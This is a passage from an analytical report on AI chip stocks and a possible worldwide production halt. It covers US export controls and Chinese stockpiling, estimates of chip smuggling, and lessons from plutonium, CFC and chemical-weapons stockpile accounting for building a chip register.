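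*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, an August 2026 newspaper feature by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, gives a lower number for the following years. It uses Epoch AI's data to report that data centers hold about 20 million AI chips and that the total doubles every nine months, which it says puts the world on pace for about 200 million by the end of 2028. The 20 million figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate in H100e for the end of 2025. Starting from 31 million H100e in mid-2026, the same growth would give about 310 million. The difference between 200 and 310 million is about six months of growth, so a small disagreement about the starting date can change the total substantially.

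For the same reason, every delay in limiting new chips adds to the existing stock. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs with 2 million H100e of computing power in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than all the chips in Epoch AI's sales table for 2022 and 2023 combined. A halt at the end of that quarter would have left a larger stock than a halt three months earlier, and the extra chips would have been the newest and longest-lasting ones.

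If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, postponing a halt in production by one year means starting with 2.5 times as much of it. At a retirement rate of 10 percent a year, owners would take almost nine years to retire the difference. If production also grows 2.5-fold in that year, postponing a freeze raises the final stock by the same factor. With six-year chip lifetimes, a freeze at the 2025 rate of production leads to 78 million H100e, and a freeze one year later leads to 195 million. The delay would make less difference to an inspector who has to find individual chips, because the number of chips grows more slowly than their computing power. On the figures for September 2025, one more year of production would have raised the number of chips by a factor of about 1.8.

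If the same agreement would also have stopped research on better algorithms, delaying it by one year would multiply what the world's chips can train by at least 7.5 (2.5 for hardware times 3 for algorithms). Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse and untracked hardware as difficult to reverse. Governments can in principle find and remove chips, but researchers would still know the algorithms.

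A long public negotiation could lengthen the delay. Barnett points out that states which expect a global ban may stockpile chips beforehand to keep some computing power outside the monitoring. The model's growth rate is based on ordinary commercial demand, but buyers who expected the factories to close would have reason to order more chips than usual and to keep quiet about where they put them.

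## What happened to China's stock after export controls

Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted which AI chips anyone may ship to China, but Chinese owners have kept using the chips they already had. Companies in China have faced several such announced limits, and they stockpiled chips. The controls are the closest real example of a limit on new chips that leaves existing chips in use, but the comparison is imperfect because factories kept supplying the rest of the world and China makes some chips itself.

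### The rules from 2022 to 2026

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | It tightens the limits and extends them to more chips |
| December 2024 | It restricts high-bandwidth memory (HBM) |
| April 2025 | It requires a license for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules |
| July 2025 | It lifts the H20 restriction, and China then restricts H20 imports |
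| January 2026 | It starts to consider licenses for the more powerful H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | It requires licenses for large-scale remote access from China to chips in other countries |

The H20 restriction lasted about three months, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The H200 policy has lasted longer but has put few chips into Chinese data centers. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the January 2026 rule caps shipments to China and Macau at half the number that US customers receive for domestic use. Myre's *Business opportunity or security threat?* (2026) reports that the US government had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies by May. Yet deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Levi Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but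 shipments remain minimal* (2026).

By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wants companies to buy Chinese chips. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent receive their first H200s, but most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In November, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting import approval (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

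Nvidia announced on November 17 that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them in one quarter. Three days later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he didn't expect the policy to change (International Business Times Australia's *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*). So at the end of 2026, the US government permits H200 sales to China, but Nvidia isn't selling them there, and China is letting in very few of the chips that Nvidia has already sold.

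### Buying before the deadline

Chinese companies had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by the April 2025 restriction, or about 220,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on chip smuggling. At 0.15 H100e each, that is nearly 1.5 million chips. This total includes all imports since the H20's introduction in 2024, so most of it was ordinary purchasing. Epoch AI's estimate of close to a million H20s in 2024 leaves roughly half a million for the first months of 2025, a much higher monthly rate than before. Some buyers may have been rushing to buy before the restriction, but demand for AI chips was also rising everywhere.

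The evidence of a rush is clearer for memory. The US announced its controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, with full compliance due on December 31. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), reports that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China that month. It puts the total that China obtained from all suppliers at 13 million, so more than half arrived between the announcement and the deadline. Buyers also had an earlier warning, since the plan leaked to Bloomberg in August (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*).

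Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight memory stacks. If 20 percent of chips fail during packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei needs ten stacks for each working chip. The 7 million stacks purchased in one month were therefore enough for 700,000 chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that a 910C has about 0.8 H100e, so these chips would provide about 550,000 H100e, two and a half times the computing power of all the H20s.

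Some buyers prepared for US rules that had not taken effect when expected. CXMT, China's main maker of memory chips, bought years' worth of manufacturing tools in 2024 because it expected the US to blacklist it. The US had not done so by September 2025, according to Patel and colleagues. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366 percent from a year before, Tom's Hardware reported. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, was due to start two months later, but the US government never enforced it. Data-center construction in Malaysia could explain part of the increase in exports.

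Patel and colleagues note that when the US restricts chipmaking equipment, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all. The delay gives Chinese companies another opportunity to stockpile, and they order several years' supply from Japanese and Dutch firms.

### From stored parts to finished chips

Besides memory, Huawei had stockpiled logic dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that it obtained more than 2.9 million from TSMC in breach of US controls, while a report quoted by Tom's Hardware gives more than 2 million. The research firm TechInsights later took apart several 910Cs and found TSMC dies and parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

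Because of these stores, Huawei could keep making finished chips after its foreign suppliers stopped delivering parts. Each 910C needs two dies and eight memory stacks. With $D$ dies, $H$ stacks and a share $y$ of chips surviving packaging, the number of working chips is

$$N = y \times \min\left(\frac{D}{2}, \frac{H}{8}\right)$$

If $y$ is 0.8, 2.9 million dies are enough for 1.16 million chips, and 13 million HBM stacks are enough for 1.3 million. Memory became the limit because Huawei could get more dies from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, but had hardly any other source of HBM.

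A September 2026 Epoch AI report on Huawei estimated how long the memory would last, assuming that Huawei got 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 of the smaller 910B, which needs four stacks, and 610,000 of the 910C. Allowing for packaging losses, the 910Bs used 1.5 million stacks and the 910Cs used 6.1 million. The remaining 2.8 million were enough for another 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI also thinks that Huawei used smuggled memory in place of some of the stockpile in 2025, which would leave enough for 430,000 instead, but it calls this part of the estimate highly speculative.

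In Epoch AI's model, the HBM stockpile runs out during 2026, up to two years after the HBM deadline. Earlier estimates were shorter. Sources told the think tank CSIS that Huawei believed it had enough HBM for a year of production, according to TrendForce's summary of the CSIS report. Patel and colleagues expected a shortage by the end of 2025. Their forecast and Epoch AI's both start from the same figure of 13 million stacks, so if that figure is wrong, both forecasts are wrong.

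Under Epoch AI's assumptions, the stored memory would go into the 910Bs and about 890,000 910Cs. The 910Cs would have the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, more than three times that of the H20s China imported as finished chips.

Huawei also found a way to use less HBM. Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign memory it couldn't make even 1 million Ascend chips in 2026. Epoch AI now expects 1.5 million, half of them a new model, the 950PR, which probably uses slower, more plentiful memory. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so it is less suited to work that constantly reads from memory, such as generating text. Even so, Huawei's expected 2026 output is about 880,000 H100e, against 23 million for Nvidia.

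The same thing could happen in a worldwide halt. The scenarios in the previous section assume that deliveries stop at once, but if the halt covered only die and memory production, packaging plants could keep making chips until they ran out of either part. Inspectors would have to count the stored parts or close the packaging lines too.

### Chips that reached China in breach of the rules

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e have been smuggled into China, about a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch combined two estimates of this total, one starting from chips that left legitimate supply chains outside China and the other from chips on sale inside China.

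The diversion estimate starts with allegations from indictments and press investigations, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100e. It reduces this total to allow for false claims and chips that never arrived, then scales it up for undetected cases. The median is 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate of total smuggling depends most on the detection rate. If 150,000 H100e of the alleged shipments reached China, and investigators and journalists detected 80 percent of all smuggling, the true total would be about 190,000. At a detection rate of 25 percent, Epoch AI's median, it would be 600,000, and at 10 percent it would be 1.5 million. The accuracy of the allegations matters much less, because Epoch AI's range of 61 to 94 percent changes the total by a factor of only 1.5.

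There is little direct evidence for the detection rate. Epoch AI based its median partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 percent) and corporate fraud (about 33 percent). It reasons that catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments, which makes detection more likely than for some other kinds of smuggling. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, the smallest total in the example would be 250,000 instead of 190,000. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of government records and concluded that its own count of diverted chips was almost certainly too low.

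Two allegations account for about 90 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list. In one, US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100e. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and about 111,000 H100e. No court has yet established either amount.

The resale estimate doesn't require such a detection rate, because it multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use a vendor. For example, if 75 vendors each sold 1,600 chips a year and together handled 82 percent of the trade, they would sell 120,000 chips out of a total of about 146,000. But Epoch AI's range for sales per vendor is wide, from 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The resulting estimate is 700,000 H100e, with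 an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The two medians are fairly close, but the estimates draw on some of the same cases. For instance, the billion dollars of sales that the *Financial Times* found in China may include some of the alleged Supermicro servers. The combined interval is narrower than either estimate's own interval partly because the researchers averaged the two, and it is too narrow if the estimates share errors.

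Two earlier estimates are somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made one for 2024. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a CNAS working paper, concludes that smuggling has probably been large enough to seriously undermine US policy. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. The table gives medians with 90 percent intervals, as Epoch AI reports them.

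| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| H100e, both years | | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

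Epoch AI's estimates differ from the others more in computing power than in number of chips, because it assumes that smugglers moved newer models. It assumes that Hopper chips made up 83 percent of the 2024 total, while CNAS assumes about 67 percent and more A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips were Blackwells. The general agreement among the three sources only weakly confirms their estimates, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its resale estimate.

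### The Megaspeed discrepancy

Chips can be hard to account for even when the importer is known. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia catalogued the hardware at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37 percent of the imports. Some could have been in storage or at sites the count missed, and Epoch AI's model allows for anything from none to all of them having gone to China.

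US authorities opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month (Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026)). In November 2026, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so suppliers need a license that the department will normally refuse. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026)).

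Malaysia was still checking that month whether a Megaspeed subsidiary there had re-exported any chips (The Business Times, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). Megaspeed's chief executive said the company had hired a US law firm to review its GPU inventory (*Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist*). About two years after the investigation began, nobody has publicly explained where the 50,000 chips are, even though their owner is known and import records and the manufacturer's own count are available.

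### A smaller share of a larger total

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That share of 20 million H100e is about 1.1 million, excluding smuggled chips. Adding the smuggling estimate gives about 1.8 million, or 9 percent of the world total, with a range of 1.4 to 2.7 million counting only the uncertainty in the smuggling estimate.

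China's share of the world's compute also fell less than Epoch AI's ownership figures suggest when smuggled chips are included. By Epoch's median estimates, smuggled compute grew about fourfold in 2025, from 159,000 to 663,000 H100 equivalents, while the world total roughly tripled. Smuggled chips' share of the total therefore rose from 2.3 to 3.3 percent.

China's stock probably grew in 2026 while its share of the world total fell. If all of Huawei's estimated output stayed in China and nothing else arrived, the stock would grow by about half, to 2.6 million H100e. If the world total reached 53 million, as in the earlier scenario of 2.5-fold growth, China's share would fall from 9 to 5 percent. Admitting the 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong would raise the share only to 6 percent, although it would add almost as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggling through 2025.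 According to CNA, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that US rules allow.

China's share fell because companies elsewhere, mostly in the United States, bought so many chips. The H20s that Chinese companies imported before April 2025 made up 1.1 percent of the world's compute at the end of that year and would make up 0.4 percent at the end of 2026. If the US government's goal is to stay ahead of China, this falling share is a success.

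China still had a large stock in absolute terms after the controls. Its 1.8 million H100e is slightly more than OpenAI used in December 2025 and nine times the amount used in the earlier example to repeat the Grok 4 training run, although the chips belong to many companies. Measuring in H100e also overstates the usefulness of Huawei's chips, because their less mature software gets less out of the hardware. Patel and colleagues report that using Huawei chips delayed the Chinese developer DeepSeek in training a model.

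The controls seem to have slowed the growth of China's stock. Patel and colleagues estimate that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. They assume SMIC would devote all its most advanced capacity to these chips, so this is an upper limit.

### How a worldwide limit would differ

Smugglers could draw on a growing supply of new chips outside China. If about half the chips they moved in 2025 were Blackwells, much of their stock was only months old. A worldwide halt in production would cut off that supply, leaving them to buy from existing owners or take chips from storage. But it would probably also raise prices, and with them the reward for hiding chips. The amount of smuggling under export controls is therefore a poor guide to how much would occur under a global ban.

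The case also provides no retirement rate, because none of the estimates of China's stock counts the chips that owners have switched off since 2022. High prices probably give owners a strong reason to keep their chips. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times its price a year earlier, according to one person who spoke to Reuters. The increase fits the argument that scarcity keeps chips in service longer, but it isn't purely an effect of US controls, because Beijing's import limits contributed to the shortage.

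Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also generally rent restricted chips in other countries. The US Commerce Department had long advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The smuggling and ownership estimates above exclude compute rented abroad, so they understate what Chinese developers could use.

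Under the November rule, a foreign data center may need a license if it begins using chips it has already installed to give Chinese companies large-scale access (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The threshold is about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). On the earlier assumptions, 750 H100s could reach Scher and colleagues' proposed training limit in about 15 days. Operators that already provide access above the threshold have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a license, so the first deadline for existing chips falls in February 2027 (Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

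## What earlier production bans did about existing stocks

The export controls on China left factories elsewhere free to keep producing. A global AI chip ban would aim to stop production everywhere, as governments have tried to do with other dangerous goods. Each time, they had to decide what to do about existing stocks.

| | New production | Existing stock | Known errors in measuring the stock |
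|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons | A proposed treaty would ban it | Governments disagree | US records can't account for 2.4 of 111.7 tonnes of plutonium |
| CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer | Countries agreed to end it by 2010 | Owners may keep it | A 5 percent error in past production can change the estimate by half |
| Chemical weapons | Banned | Owners must declare and destroy it | Several countries left weapons out of their declarations |

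### The dispute over fissile material

The proposed Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty would ban new production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. These fissile materials make a nuclear explosion possible. Governments have discussed the treaty for decades at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which acts only by consensus. A 1995 compromise called the Shannon mandate left open whether the treaty would also cover existing stocks, and the conference has still not produced a treaty.

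Pakistan has been the most persistent objector. In 2025, it told a UN committee that a treaty covering only future production would be a "non-starter" because it would preserve the advantage of countries with large stocks. It also called the treaty "cost-free" for its main advocates. The Express Tribune reports that Pakistan is ready to consider a treaty covering past production and has submitted a working paper on one. According to Dawn, an earlier Pakistani ambassador, Zamir Akram, denied that his country alone was responsible for the deadlock, noting that the conference had no consensus on negotiating nuclear disarmament either.

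Countries that prefer to start with production reply that adding stocks to the talks could delay any treaty indefinitely while stocks kept growing. Inspectors can also monitor a few production plants more easily than they can measure the material inside warheads, whose designs are secret. Twelve countries, including Japan, Australia and Germany, have kept the proposal on the agenda of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review meetings, where they submitted a working paper on it (Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference*).

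The United States has used the issue to criticize China. According to CISS (2026), a Pakistani research institute, the US representative told the conference that China was the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers without a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons. If so, a ban could prevent growth in China's stock. But, as Pakistan says, it would constrain the other four very little. Cumulative US plutonium production, for example, was 103.4 tonnes in both 1994 and 2009.

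A halt in AI chip production would raise a similar dispute about fairness. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so China could object for the same reason as Pakistan.

However, a chip ban would hurt the leading owners. The US plutonium stock had stopped growing long before anyone proposed freezing it at its present level, but American companies are still adding AI chips quickly. Their advantage would also fade as chips failed, whereas plutonium-239, the main type in weapons, has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

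### Reconstructing past plutonium production

Even if governments agreed to include existing stocks, they would have to find out how large those stocks were. The best public test is the U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944-2009* (2012). The department added up all the plutonium that the government had made or acquired, subtracted everything that had left the stock, and compared the result with what it actually held. In tonnes, the calculation is

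$$111.7 - 14.0 + 0.1 - 95.4 = 2.4$$

The government acquired 111.7 tonnes, 14.0 tonnes left the stock, and 95.4 tonnes remained. The "inventory difference", the amount that should be in storage according to the records but isn't, was 2.4 tonnes. Classified transactions and rounding account for the remaining discrepancy of 0.1 tonnes.

That is only 2.1 percent of the total. But the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so 2.4 tonnes would be enough for about 300.

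The department doesn't think anyone stole the missing plutonium. Much of it probably went into waste without a proper record. Between 1954 and 1970, the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado recorded 333 kilograms of plutonium in waste it sent to Idaho for burial. A later study raised the figure to 1,101 kilograms, because workers had no good way to measure what was in the containers. Correcting the balance for this waste would remove about a third of the inventory difference.

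The inventory difference had been 2.8 tonnes in the department's 1996 report. It fell because workers recovered about 0.4 tonnes of plutonium while clearing out Rocky Flats and Hanford, a production site in Washington State.

An outside estimate suggests that the uncertainty may be larger than 2 percent. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium wastes from the US nuclear weapons complex* gives a preliminary figure of 12.7 tonnes discarded as waste by 2009, while the official balance deducts 7.8 tonnes. Using the higher figure would turn the shortfall of 2.4 tonnes into a surplus of 2.5 tonnes, meaning the government would have more plutonium than its recorded acquisitions could explain. The two figures may not cover the same waste, but a small inventory difference still doesn't prove that every entry in the balance is accurate, because errors can cancel out.

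South Africa's case shows that outside inspectors can check a declared stockpile when the government cooperates. The country dismantled its six nuclear weapons before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. IAEA inspectors then compared its declaration of enriched uranium with the operating records of the plant that had made it, and found them consistent. But the program was small, and the government wanted to prove that it had given up its weapons.

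AI chips should be easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. Plutonium passes through a plant as liquid, powder and scrap, so each measurement of its weight adds some error. Inspectors can count chips one by one and check their serial numbers against sales records. Epoch AI estimated Nvidia's shipments without the company's internal records and came within 3 percent of Nvidia's own total.

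But shipments are only one part of the balance. The US government also had records of what left its stock and a physical inventory of what remained, and nobody has either for the world's AI chips. Even a chip count with an error of 2.1 percent would miss about 430,000 of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, more than twice the amount needed to repeat the Grok 4 training run in 72 days.

Hidden plutonium also stays useful longer than hidden chips. Plutonium from the 1960s still works in a weapon, while chips lose value as better ones appear, at least until a ban stops production.

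### Ozone-depleting gases in old equipment

The Montreal Protocol, which took effect in the late 1980s, phased out production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), first in richer countries and then in developing ones. By then, refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam already contained large amounts of these gases. Scientists call this stock a bank. The protocol doesn't prohibit emissions from banks, so the gas can leak out for decades after production ends.

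Researchers have to estimate how much gas remains in refrigerators and walls because nobody can inspect them all. One method is to subtract total past emissions from total past production. They infer the emissions from the amount of gas in the atmosphere and how long it survives there.

Lickley, Solomon and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions*, showed that this method is very sensitive to its inputs. Raising reported production of CFC-11, a gas used mainly in foam, by 5 percent made the estimated bank in 2011 about 50 percent larger. For example, suppose 90 tonnes escaped. If factories produced 100 tonnes, 10 remain, but if they produced 105, 15 remain. The assumed atmospheric lifetime matters just as much. With a lifetime of 45 years, the calculation left no CFC-11 in the bank by 2010, but with an average of about 63 years it left close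 to a million tonnes.

Another method follows the gas from production into equipment:

$$B_t = (1-d_t)P_t + (1-r_t)B_{t-1}$$

Here $B_t$ is the bank in year $t$, $P_t$ is production, $d_t$ is the share of new gas that escapes immediately, and $r_t$ is the share of the existing bank that escapes that year. The equation is nearly the same as the earlier one for the stock of AI chips, with leaks in place of retirements.

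Lickley and colleagues combined the two methods. They started with a plausible range for each input, then gave more weight to combinations that matched the emissions inferred from the atmosphere. They concluded that total production of CFC-11 from 1955 to 2016 was probably 13 percent higher than earlier scientific assessments had assumed, and that the bank was larger too. They also found a substantial bank of CFC-12, a refrigerant, although the latest international assessment had concluded this bank was empty.

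These errors matter for policy. In the same study, leaving the banks in place delayed the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years and added the equivalent of 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to future emissions. Destroying the banks in 2000 would have prevented another 25 billion tonnes, so most of the climate benefit had already been lost by waiting.

In *Bayesian assessment of chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC) and halon banks*, Lickley, Daniel and colleagues (2022) later extended the method to more chemicals and again found larger banks than official assessments had. Their median estimates of past production were 9 percent above the reported amount for CFC-12 and 50 percent above it for halon 1211, a gas used in fire extinguishers. The estimates remain unsettled, because some of that gap could come from leaks during manufacturing or from wrong assumptions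 about how long the gases last in the atmosphere.

*Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) estimates a slightly smaller bank for CFC-11. It models product lifetimes with a Weibull curve, which engineers also use for chip failures. In its baseline, the bank peaked at about 2 million tonnes around 1995. It was 1.27 million tonnes in 2010, the deadline for ending production, and 680,000 tonnes in 2025, with a range of 350,000 to 950,000. A complete ban would therefore have taken more than 15 years to halve the stock. Much of the uncertainty comes from product lifetimes, which earlier studies had assumed to be anything from 25 to 75 years for the same kinds of building foam.

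Uncertainty about the bank also made it harder to tell whether anyone was breaking the production ban. CFC-11 emissions rose unexpectedly after 2012, and atmospheric measurements implied about 69,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2018. In their 2020 study, Lickley and colleagues could not explain the increase without unreported production. Liu and colleagues found that old products could have emitted 26,000 to 56,000 tonnes a year, so they think others have overestimated illegal production. Their middle scenario puts the total at 135,000 tonnes, while the protocol's technical panel estimated 320,000 to 700,000.

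Inspectors enforcing a chip ban would face a similar problem if they found chips at an undeclared site, because the chips might be old or newly made. They would have better evidence, though, since a chip's model and serial number can help show when a factory made it, while CFC-11 from 1985 is chemically the same as CFC-11 from 2015. But escaping CFCs show up in air samples no matter who releases them. The closest equivalent for chips is electricity use, and chips in storage don't use any.

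The CFC record also shows the risk of waiting too long to count. Most of the AI chips ever made are probably still working, so a 5 percent error in estimating past production would change today's estimate of the stock by only about 5 percent. Suppose inspectors later believed that factories had made 20 million chips before a ban and that owners had since scrapped 18 million, leaving 2 million. If the factories had actually made 21 million, 3 million would remain, 50 percent more than inspectors thought. Overstating the number of scrapped chips by a million would cause an error of the same size.

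Exemptions can undermine a production ban too. The Montreal Protocol doesn't restrict CFCs that factories use as ingredients for other chemicals. Governments allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5 percent of the gas would escape (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026, *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*). For one such gas, CFC-113, Lickley and colleagues estimated emissions about ten times as high as that assumption implies, though they couldn't identify the source. A chip ban that exempted processors for gaming or scientific work would depend on similar assumptions about where those processors ended up.

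### Declaring and destroying chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with existing stocks most directly. Since 1997, it has required members to destroy their chemical weapons and banned them from making new ones, according to Chemistry World's *World's declared stockpiles of chemical weapons destroyed as US finishes the job*. Each member declares its stocks, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verify their destruction.

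Destroying the world's declared chemical weapons took 26 years. The United States destroyed the last one on July 7, 2023, at a plant in Kentucky, which brought the total destroyed worldwide to 72,304 tonnes, according to the OPCW (2023). The average was about 2,800 tonnes a year.

The OPCW can give the declared total to the nearest 10 kilograms, but nobody knows how much its members left out. Albania accidentally omitted about 16 tonnes of chemical agent, which it found in old bunkers years after joining the convention. Libya declared its weapons in 2004, but Muammar Gaddafi deliberately hid hundreds of artillery shells filled with mustard agent, which the new government revealed after his fall in 2011. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes after joining in 2013, and inspectors then spent years questioning gaps in its declaration.

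Some chemical weapons may remain outside the declared stocks. Inquirer News' *US destroys its last chemical weapons, watchdog hails milestone* reports that some countries are believed to have secret reserves. Four countries had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when the last declared weapon was destroyed, and the OPCW says that old and abandoned weapons still need to be recovered.

AI chips can be shredded, so destroying them would be technically much simpler than destroying shells filled with nerve agent. Persuading owners to hand them over would be harder, because the chips earn money for private companies, while armies had little use for their aging chemical shells. A new B200 costs $37,000 and provides 2.5 H100e, so replacing the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would cost about $300 billion. Governments that ordered the chips destroyed would face demands for compensation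 on that scale.

Hidden chips are also harder to use than hidden shells. A shell can sit in a bunker for years without electricity and still be dangerous, while a thousand H100s need about 1.4 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, throughout a training run. Most chips also began as commercial products, so manufacturers and buyers have invoices that inspectors could compare with a government's declaration. Secret weapons programs leave few such records outside the government that ran them.

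## Counting chips already in use: proposals and tests

To build a register of existing chips, governments would first choose a baseline date. Every owner would declare the type, serial number and location of each chip it held on that date. Inspectors would compare the declarations with sales records, then visit sites to check that the declared chips were there and to look into any differences. They would also have to keep tracking the counted chips, or the register would soon be out of date.

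After that, factory inspections could keep the total current. If inspectors located 18 million chips in the baseline count, then recorded 5 million new ones at the factories and watched owners destroy 1 million, the register would show 22 million without another worldwide search.

The uncounted remainder is the part of the stock that no declaration, record or inspection has accounted for. In the simplest case it is

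$$U = P - X - D$$

where $P$ is everything manufacturers have ever produced, $X$ is what inspectors accept no longer exists, and $D$ is what they have located. If manufacturers produced 20 million H100e, owners scrapped 0.5 million and inspectors located 18.5 million, then 1 million is unaccounted for. Some of that may be in transit, and some may have gone to a scrapyard without any paperwork.

### How the proposals treat existing chips

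Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to track chips. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They could start immediately, but only if governments let them in. Alternatively, chips could report their own locations remotely. This would reveal less to foreign inspectors, perhaps only the chips' general location, but it would require better security than current chips have.

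Both methods track chips instead of searching for secret data centers. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips because hidden sites may be hard to detect, developers may be able to train one model across several sites, and chips come through a narrow supply chain. The supply chain helps less with chips sold years ago, since their first buyers may have resold them.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed plan for existing chips. Owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work, such as running existing models, but any group of chips totaling more than 16 H100e would have to be in a monitored facility. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100e could mostly stay where they are and add monitoring equipment, while clusters below 1,000 H100e would move to secured sites. Governments could buy chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who cooperated.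 They could also buy broken chips and certify their destruction to prevent anyone from repairing them for use elsewhere.

Each government would search its own territory for chips, using mandatory declarations and the last few years of sales records from chip designers and server makers. It would then need to convince other governments that it had not missed or hidden any. Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors could check samples of the sales records instead of reading all of them.

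Sampling is good at detecting widespread errors. If 1 percent of the entries were false, a random sample of 300 would include at least one false entry 95 percent of the time. If only 0.1 percent were false, the chance would fall to 26 percent. Inspectors can sample only what is on a list, so this method can't find a site or a sale that the records leave out.

The plan starts with the largest clusters. The table compares the plan's deadlines with the time each cluster would need for a training run at the agreement's limit of $10^{24}$ operations.

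| Cluster size (H100e) | Deadline for registration | Time needed for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | Under 1.2 days |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 1.2 to 12 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 12 to 117 days |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 117 days to 2 years |
| Under 16 | None | Over 2 years |

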